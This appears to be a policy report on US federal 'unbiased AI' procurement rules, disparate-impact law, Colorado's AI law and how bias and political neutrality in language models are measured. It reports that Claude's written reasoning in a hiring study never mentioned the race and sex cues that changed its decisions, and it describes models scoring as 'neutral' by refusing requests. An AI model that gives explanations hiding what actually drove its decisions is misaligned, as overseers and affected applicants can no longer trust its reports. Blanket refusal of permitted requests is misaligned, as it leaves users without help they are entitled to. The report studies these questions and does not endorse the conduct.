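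As evidence that the administration would use purchasing this way, they cited its dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The Pentagon had clashed with Anthropic over the possible use of the company's Claude model for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and nearly a dozen quickly did. The episode shows that the administration will withdraw business from a company over a policy disagreement. It is weaker evidence about the Unbiased AI Principles, because the disagreement concerned permitted uses of the model, not political slant.

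There are also signs of pressure outside the contracts. In March 2025 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed 15 technology companies about their past efforts to "advance equity" in AI and reduce biased outputs, AP reported. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that people in industry accept the science on bias but wonder whether acting on it will bring them into conflict with the administration. Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations, said the July order was "freaking tech companies out" and suggested some might respond with "anti-woke" versions of their products (WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*). These reports describe worry, but none identifies a model that a company changed because of the order.

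EPIC, CDT and EFF wrote to GSA again on 3 August 2026, this time with the civil rights and technology group Upturn. According to EPIC's summary of the letter (EPIC, 2026), the groups found the second draft substantially better, partly because GSA had dropped a demand that AI systems produce outputs for "all lawful purposes". They still wanted GSA to remove the principles altogether, because the government would use its own benchmarks to judge models against undefined standards.

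### What civil rights groups asked for

Civil rights groups wanted GSA to replace the principles with protection against algorithmic bias. By then, their public position had become more conciliatory. In July 2025 Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, who directs technology policy work at the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, said that "there is no such thing as woke AI" (*Center for Civil Rights and Technology Responds to Administration’s AI Procurement*, 2025). She distinguished only between AI that discriminates and AI that works for real people, which did not account for failures like Gemini's false pictures. Eight months later the Leadership Conference signed the National Fair Housing Alliance letter, whose signatories accepted that keeping AI from becoming a partisan weapon is a legitimate goal.

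They asked GSA to make several changes on discrimination:

- Contractors would have to show that their systems, as the government uses them, comply with civil rights laws on housing, credit, employment and disability.
- Outside auditors would check this compliance, and contractors would give the results to the agency and, where appropriate, the public.
- The word "bias" would expressly include unlawful discrimination wherever it appears in the clause.
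- AI systems could refuse a request if carrying it out would break anti-discrimination law.
- Contractors would not have to report changes they had made to a model to comply with anti-discrimination rules, including foreign ones.

Civil rights laws already bind agencies and many companies, so the proposed requirements would mainly add a duty to produce evidence. An outside civil rights audit would probably include the comparison between demographic groups that OMB no longer requires.

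The administration's supporters could answer that this would replace one contested set of values with another. Trump had told agencies in April 2025 to pull back from enforcing disparate-impact liability, and the six groups defended disparate-impact analysis by name, arguing that it cannot be an "ideological dogma" because courts recognise it and Congress has written it into law. That is a good argument under existing statutes, but it doesn't settle whether Congress should keep them. The closest measure to the audits the groups wanted is the Energy Department's contract clause, which requires tests for demographic bias but lets contractors run them.

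### Reactions to the final clause

The critics wanted different things, and some did not address the principles at all. In its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected only to the licence for "any lawful Government purpose". It warned, for example, that an agency could lawfully use AI to profile people who claim disability benefits and single out those most likely to abandon an appeal. On its website, ARI cited the comments from CDT, EFF and their partners as further opposition to the licence.

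Most of the reactions Will collected in October 2026 were favourable. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to the principles. She thought GSA had gone about as far as Trump's order allowed. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT said the shorter text would have "significantly fewer harmful effects", but that an official with a political agenda could still interpret words such as "objectivity" broadly and try to pressure a vendor. A GSA spokesperson said the revisions reflected how the agency had worked with the people who commented.

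Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, wants the government to test AI models for bias, which she called a significant problem. EFF's *President Trump’s War On “Woke AI” Is A Civil Liberties Nightmare* likewise opposes using machine learning for predictive policing because of bias. But McSherry was troubled that GSA had put bias in the same sentence as "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that could mean very different things to different people. She asked for requirements that contractors and reasonably educated members of the public could understand.

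### Fairness and safety researchers after the cuts

NIST dropped "AI fairness" and "AI safety" from its consortium agreement at the same time, a copy obtained by AP confirms. The two terms belong to research communities that have often disagreed. Fairness is a central concern of AI ethics, which focuses on injustice and other harms that AI already causes. AI safety researchers have mostly tried to anticipate the dangers of more capable systems, including human extinction.

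In *Trump’s AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, Goldman (2025) observed that both groups had lost their influence in Washington to people who wanted faster development and less regulation. The two had differed on priorities and tone, she wrote, but both believed AI needed guardrails. She expected them to regain influence only if something went wrong and the public pushed back.

Researchers have written little about whether shared losses made allies of AI fairness and AI safety advocates. The open letter on bias is a small sign of common ground. Its signatories include a member of AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to safety research, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist prominent in warning about the dangers of advanced AI. The letter cites the first International AI Safety Report as evidence that bias causes harm. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that testing systems before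 and after release had wide support, even among people whose proposals did not mention discrimination. But when Smith criticised the NIST edit, she listed all three deleted terms and defended only "AI fairness" and "responsible AI".

Studies still find AI safety and AI ethics research far apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps connections across more than 6,000 papers and finds that researchers cluster strongly within their own field, with fragile links between the two. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which analyses 3,555 papers, also describes a persistent divide, although researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducible research and weak governance. Papers take time to publish, so these studies might not yet reflect any improvement in relations that began in 2025. According to *Studying People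 to Study AI* (2026), some scholars who work across both communities are trying to close the gap.

Some civil rights advocacy already draws on ideas from AI safety. The civil rights groups behind the National Fair Housing Alliance letter asked the government to fund research on alignment, the safety field's term for making AI systems act as people intend. They wanted methods that contractors could apply and agencies could audit, and argued that demanding neutrality without such methods would reward companies for merely appearing to comply.

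## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

### Unequal outcomes as evidence of bias

The dispute over contract terms reflects an older legal dispute about whether a gap between groups is evidence of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as rejecting a job applicant because she is a woman. An employer's policy can have a disparate impact even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Taft's *Executive Order 14281* gives the example of requiring a high school diploma for a job, which could exclude more people from some protected groups than from others. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact as discrimination in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, and Congress added it to Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact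 Liability*.

An applicant who sues under Title VII has to show that a particular practice causes the gap, not just that a gap exists. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer as well with a smaller gap, if the employer refuses to adopt it. The hiring tool described earlier, which rejected 23 of 50 qualified women and 5 of 50 qualified men, would be hard to defend as necessary.

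Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025 to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. He wrote that equal treatment under the law "guarantees equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes" (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*). He directed all agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws and regulations that include disparate-impact liability. He also directed the Attorney General to repeal or amend such rules under Title VI, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, and the administration to review pending investigations, lawsuits and settlements (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity*, 2025). According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*, the order covered the agencies that police hiring and consumer lending, and pushed them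 to ask courts to lift injunctions they had won.

Applicants can still sue employers on their own, because the statute is unchanged. But a disparate-impact case needs data on hundreds of decisions, and a rejected applicant knows only about their own rejection. Federal investigators can demand that data, so their withdrawal matters more for hiring software than for a diploma requirement, which anyone can read in the job advertisement.

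The administration argues that disparate-impact liability pushes institutions to rebalance their results by race. Suppose, as a second example, that a job requires a licence, which 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants hold. A perfectly accurate tool would pass 60 men and 40 women. An employer who wanted to avoid any gap could pass 50 of each, but only by rejecting 10 men who hold the licence and accepting 10 women who don't.

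The law does not require this, since the employer could defend the licence requirement as necessary. The administration's argument is therefore strongest where employers would rather adjust their numbers than pay for a lawsuit. Researchers could study how common such employers are by comparing how companies change their hiring tools when the threat of a suit rises or falls, and Order 14281 has created an opportunity for that comparison.

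### Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination when they build or use AI for decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and student admissions. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws he considered burdensome (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He wrote that Colorado's ban "may even force AI models to produce false results" (quoted in Workplace Privacy Report, *A Closer Look at the President's Latest Executive Order*, 2025).

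Whether reducing a gap makes results false depends on what causes the gap. Correcting the first hiring tool so that it recognised the 23 qualified women would make its results more accurate, while forcing equal pass rates in the licence example would make the results less accurate. Trump's objection fits the licence example, but he applied it to a law that would also have covered the hiring tool.

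xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to overturn the Colorado law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit two weeks later. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection in two ways. Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, and it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress historic discrimination. The exemption is the easier target. A state that bans discrimination by algorithm but allows some of it for a favoured purpose has to explain why the permitted kind is different, and the administration could fairly describe that choice as a political one.

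*Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the law while the case continued. Colorado's legislators then replaced the law before the courts had to settle the argument. The new bill passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May.

The replacement drops the requirements that companies take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and run risk management programmes, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). It focuses on informing people. From 1 January 2027, a company that uses AI to materially influence a decision about someone's job, home, loan, insurance, education, health care or public benefits must tell that person. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the system's role in plain language within 30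 days. People can also correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

Colorado thus kept the requirement to notify people after an adverse decision, which OMB had dropped for federal agencies. Like OMB, it dropped the part of its rules that dealt directly with differences between groups. An applicant will learn that software helped to reject her, but not whether it rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

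The administration was only partly responsible for Colorado's decision to narrow its AI law. Polis had reservations when he signed the original law, and legislators tried and failed to amend it twice in 2025. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) treats the federal order and the lawsuit as background to negotiations that had started for local reasons among companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and schools.

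The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers against deceptive business practices, continued the campaign after the ban was gone. Trump's December order gave it 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require companies to alter truthful AI outputs. It published a proposal on 1 July 2026 (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The FTC (2026) reasons that customers expect accurate and objective answers, so a company that distorts its answers for an undisclosed ideological purpose may be deceiving them. On this reasoning, a state law that requires such distortion would conflict with the federal prohibition on deception, which would override it. The FTC named Colorado's law as an example.

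This argument depends on the word "undisclosed". It would be hard to accuse a company of deceiving its customers if it had told them that it adjusted a hiring tool to comply with state law. A policy statement also cannot override a state law unless a court agrees with it.

Colorado is still preparing to enforce its new law. The state's draft rules of October 2026 keep the January deadline, although its attorney general promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the promise is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules.

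### What happens when language models screen applicants

Researchers can test for discrimination without first deciding who is qualified. They submit the same resume twice, changing only the name, so any difference in the result comes from what the name suggests about the applicant.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used this method on commercial and open-source LLMs, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet. (Marks works for Anthropic, which makes Claude.) They asked each model to screen candidates and tested four versions of an instruction not to discriminate. The instructions almost eliminated the gaps when the prompt contained little other information.

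The gaps returned when Karvonen and Marks made the task more like real hiring by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, the three commercial models selected Black candidates for interviews at rates 6% to 9% higher than white candidates with the same resumes. Asking the models to reason before they answered removed this gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The largest gap in the study was about 12%, averaged over the four instructions. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men.

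The gap stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds from the text of Meta's careers page, although those phrases were an obvious possible cause.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10% to 11% more often. Karvonen and Marks examined the 63 resumes for which its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and found no mention of either in its written reasoning. Leaving out names does not fully remove the bias, because models also favoured candidates who listed an alumni group from a historically Black college. That result is less certain, since a college can suggest more than race.

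Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the models internally. An LLM represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. They averaged the activations for prompts about Black candidates and for prompts about white candidates, and used the difference between the averages as a direction that tracks race. They then adjusted the activations for every new resume:

new activations = old activations − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

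If the white average were at 3 on this line and the Black average at 1, the researchers would move every candidate to 2, leaving the model much less information about race to act on. They did the same for sex. In the four open-source models they adjusted, the gaps usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. A company that rents a commercial model usually cannot access the model's activations, so it would depend on the developer to make this change.

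These results do not show how large the gaps are in actual hiring. The real resumes all came from information technology, the prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, and the study compared only Black with white and male with female candidates. Karvonen and Marks cite a large study by An and colleagues, which included job descriptions and found race and gender gaps of just 1% to 2%. The models they tested are now well over a year old.

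Even so, the findings are awkward for both sides. The administration can cite them as evidence that LLMs can disadvantage white and male applicants. This evidence does not rely on disparate impact, because the model treats two people with the same resume differently, and Order 14281 leaves that kind of discrimination illegal. But finding it required comparing results by race and sex, which OMB no longer requires agencies to do before they use an AI system. If the administration is worried about discrimination against white men, it has good reason to restore that requirement.

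Fairness researchers can cite the same results as proof that measurement is necessary and that a reassuring result in a simple test means little. However, Biden's policies were written mainly with already disadvantaged groups in mind, and anyone who looked only for bias against those groups would have missed these gaps. The developers' efforts to prevent discrimination may have caused the gaps, but Karvonen and Marks did not establish this.

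Resume experiments also don't show whether a tool picks good employees. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares several LLMs with a specialised hiring model on accuracy as well as bias. A more decisive test would track applicants after they were hired and check whether the tool had judged each group equally well. The employer would have to hire some people the tool had rejected to find out whether it was wrong about them.

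### Whether anyone can measure political neutrality

The two sides reverse their usual positions on ideological bias. The administration wants to judge a system by its outputs, while its critics doubt that the results mean much. The Center for Democracy & Technology responded to the July order with an analysis of the practical difficulties of defining and measuring "neutral" AI.

Paired prompts are a useful but imperfect way to measure a model's political lean. An evaluator asks a model for a short essay arguing that voters should have to show photo identification, and separately for one arguing that they should not. Suppose the first essay is a confident 400 words, while the second is 250 words and ends with a warning about election fraud. The evaluator marks the pair as favouring the first side. If 100 such pairs on different subjects produce 70 even results, 22 that favour the left and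 8 that favour the right, the model leans left by 14 points on this test.

The calculation is easy, but the lean it measures depends on which 100 subjects somebody selected, what they counted as the opposite of each position, and which essays a person or another AI model judged equally good. A different set of subjects could move the result by more than 14 points.

Equal treatment is also the wrong goal for some questions. If the pair asks whether human activity is warming the planet, a model that argues both sides with equal confidence is even-handed but misleading. It would do well on the order's neutrality principle and badly on truth-seeking. An evaluator can avoid this conflict by testing only questions of value, but political opponents often disagree about which questions those are.

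A model can also get a perfect score by declining every request. Researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI call this approximating neutrality by refusal, according to Defense One (2026), which describes Claude as one of the most successful models at avoiding political positions. This kind of neutrality is useless to someone who wants a speech written, but it may be ideal for someone asking a government chatbot about a tax form.

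Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) argues that true political neutrality is impossible but that developers can approximate it. That seems right, and it weakens the strongest claims on both sides. Tests can be informative even if perfect neutrality is impossible, so critics go too far if they dismiss all of them. A model that praises one party's candidate and refuses to praise the other's is slanted by any reasonable definition. But GSA's contract terms let the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" without defining the phrase, and a small lean on one set of prompts is poor evidence for suspending a product.

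Older methods are less reliable. Many researchers have given chatbots political quizzes that place people on a left-right scale, which Nextgov's *The Pentagon's 'woke AI' problem* (2026) calls an imperfect measure. People are more likely to ask a chatbot to summarise a bill or explain a news story than to take a quiz, and a slant in its answer may lie in what it leaves out. Paired prompts are closer to ordinary use, but they can also miss omissions, and views that belong to neither side of the pair.

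Trump's order bans only slant that a developer builds in intentionally, and an official cannot determine intent from a chatbot's outputs. An official who infers a violation from a lopsided score reasons much like a plaintiff in a disparate-impact case. The stakes differ, since the government, as a customer, may refuse a product for reasons that would not justify a penalty. Still, if the administration accepts unequal outputs as evidence of a chatbot's political slant, it cannot easily dismiss unequal error rates as grounds for questioning a hiring tool.

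Evaluators could produce better evidence by publishing their prompts, asking reviewers from both parties to score the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and reporting how often the reviewers agree. High agreement would show that people with opposing views can recognise the same slant, while low agreement would support the critics.

### What the order has changed in practice

The order's supporters and critics both expected it to influence how companies build models. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that often criticises the administration, wrote in 2025 that when a company changes a model to satisfy federal buyers, it also changes the answers that students and the rest of the public receive. But the institute also thought companies might issue reassuring messages about neutrality and leave their models mostly unchanged.

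The Pentagon treated two AI companies differently. According to a March 2026 commentary in Nextgov, answers from Grok, the xAI chatbot then on its way into classified military systems, had shifted to reflect Musk's political beliefs, and Musk had publicly pushed for a "fix" after he disliked one answer. The Pentagon had not tried to make Grok more neutral as a condition of buying it. Meanwhile, the government was abandoning Claude, which officials had attacked as "woke" although it tended to avoid political positions.

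If this account is right, officials applied the neutrality principle unevenly. A developer who adjusts a chatbot to match its owner's politics is doing what the order describes, whichever party benefits, unless users can readily see the adjustment.

However, the comparison comes from a commentary that acknowledges that political bias is hard to measure. OMB's guidance excludes national security systems, and the Pentagon did not issue its own rules until October, so the principles may not have applied to the officials who chose Grok. The dispute with Anthropic was also about permitted uses of Claude. The episode is better evidence that the administration tolerated a slant in Grok than that it punished Anthropic for a slant in Claude.

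Grok is not an example of a model that changed because of Trump's order either, since the commentary attributes its shift to Musk. To detect such a change, researchers would need to run the same paired prompts on versions of a model from before and after July 2025, and the developer would need to disclose why it made any adjustment. Federal agencies may already have some of that information, because they can ask vendors for their bias evaluations. But OMB's list of optional disclosures does not include changes made to comply with the order.
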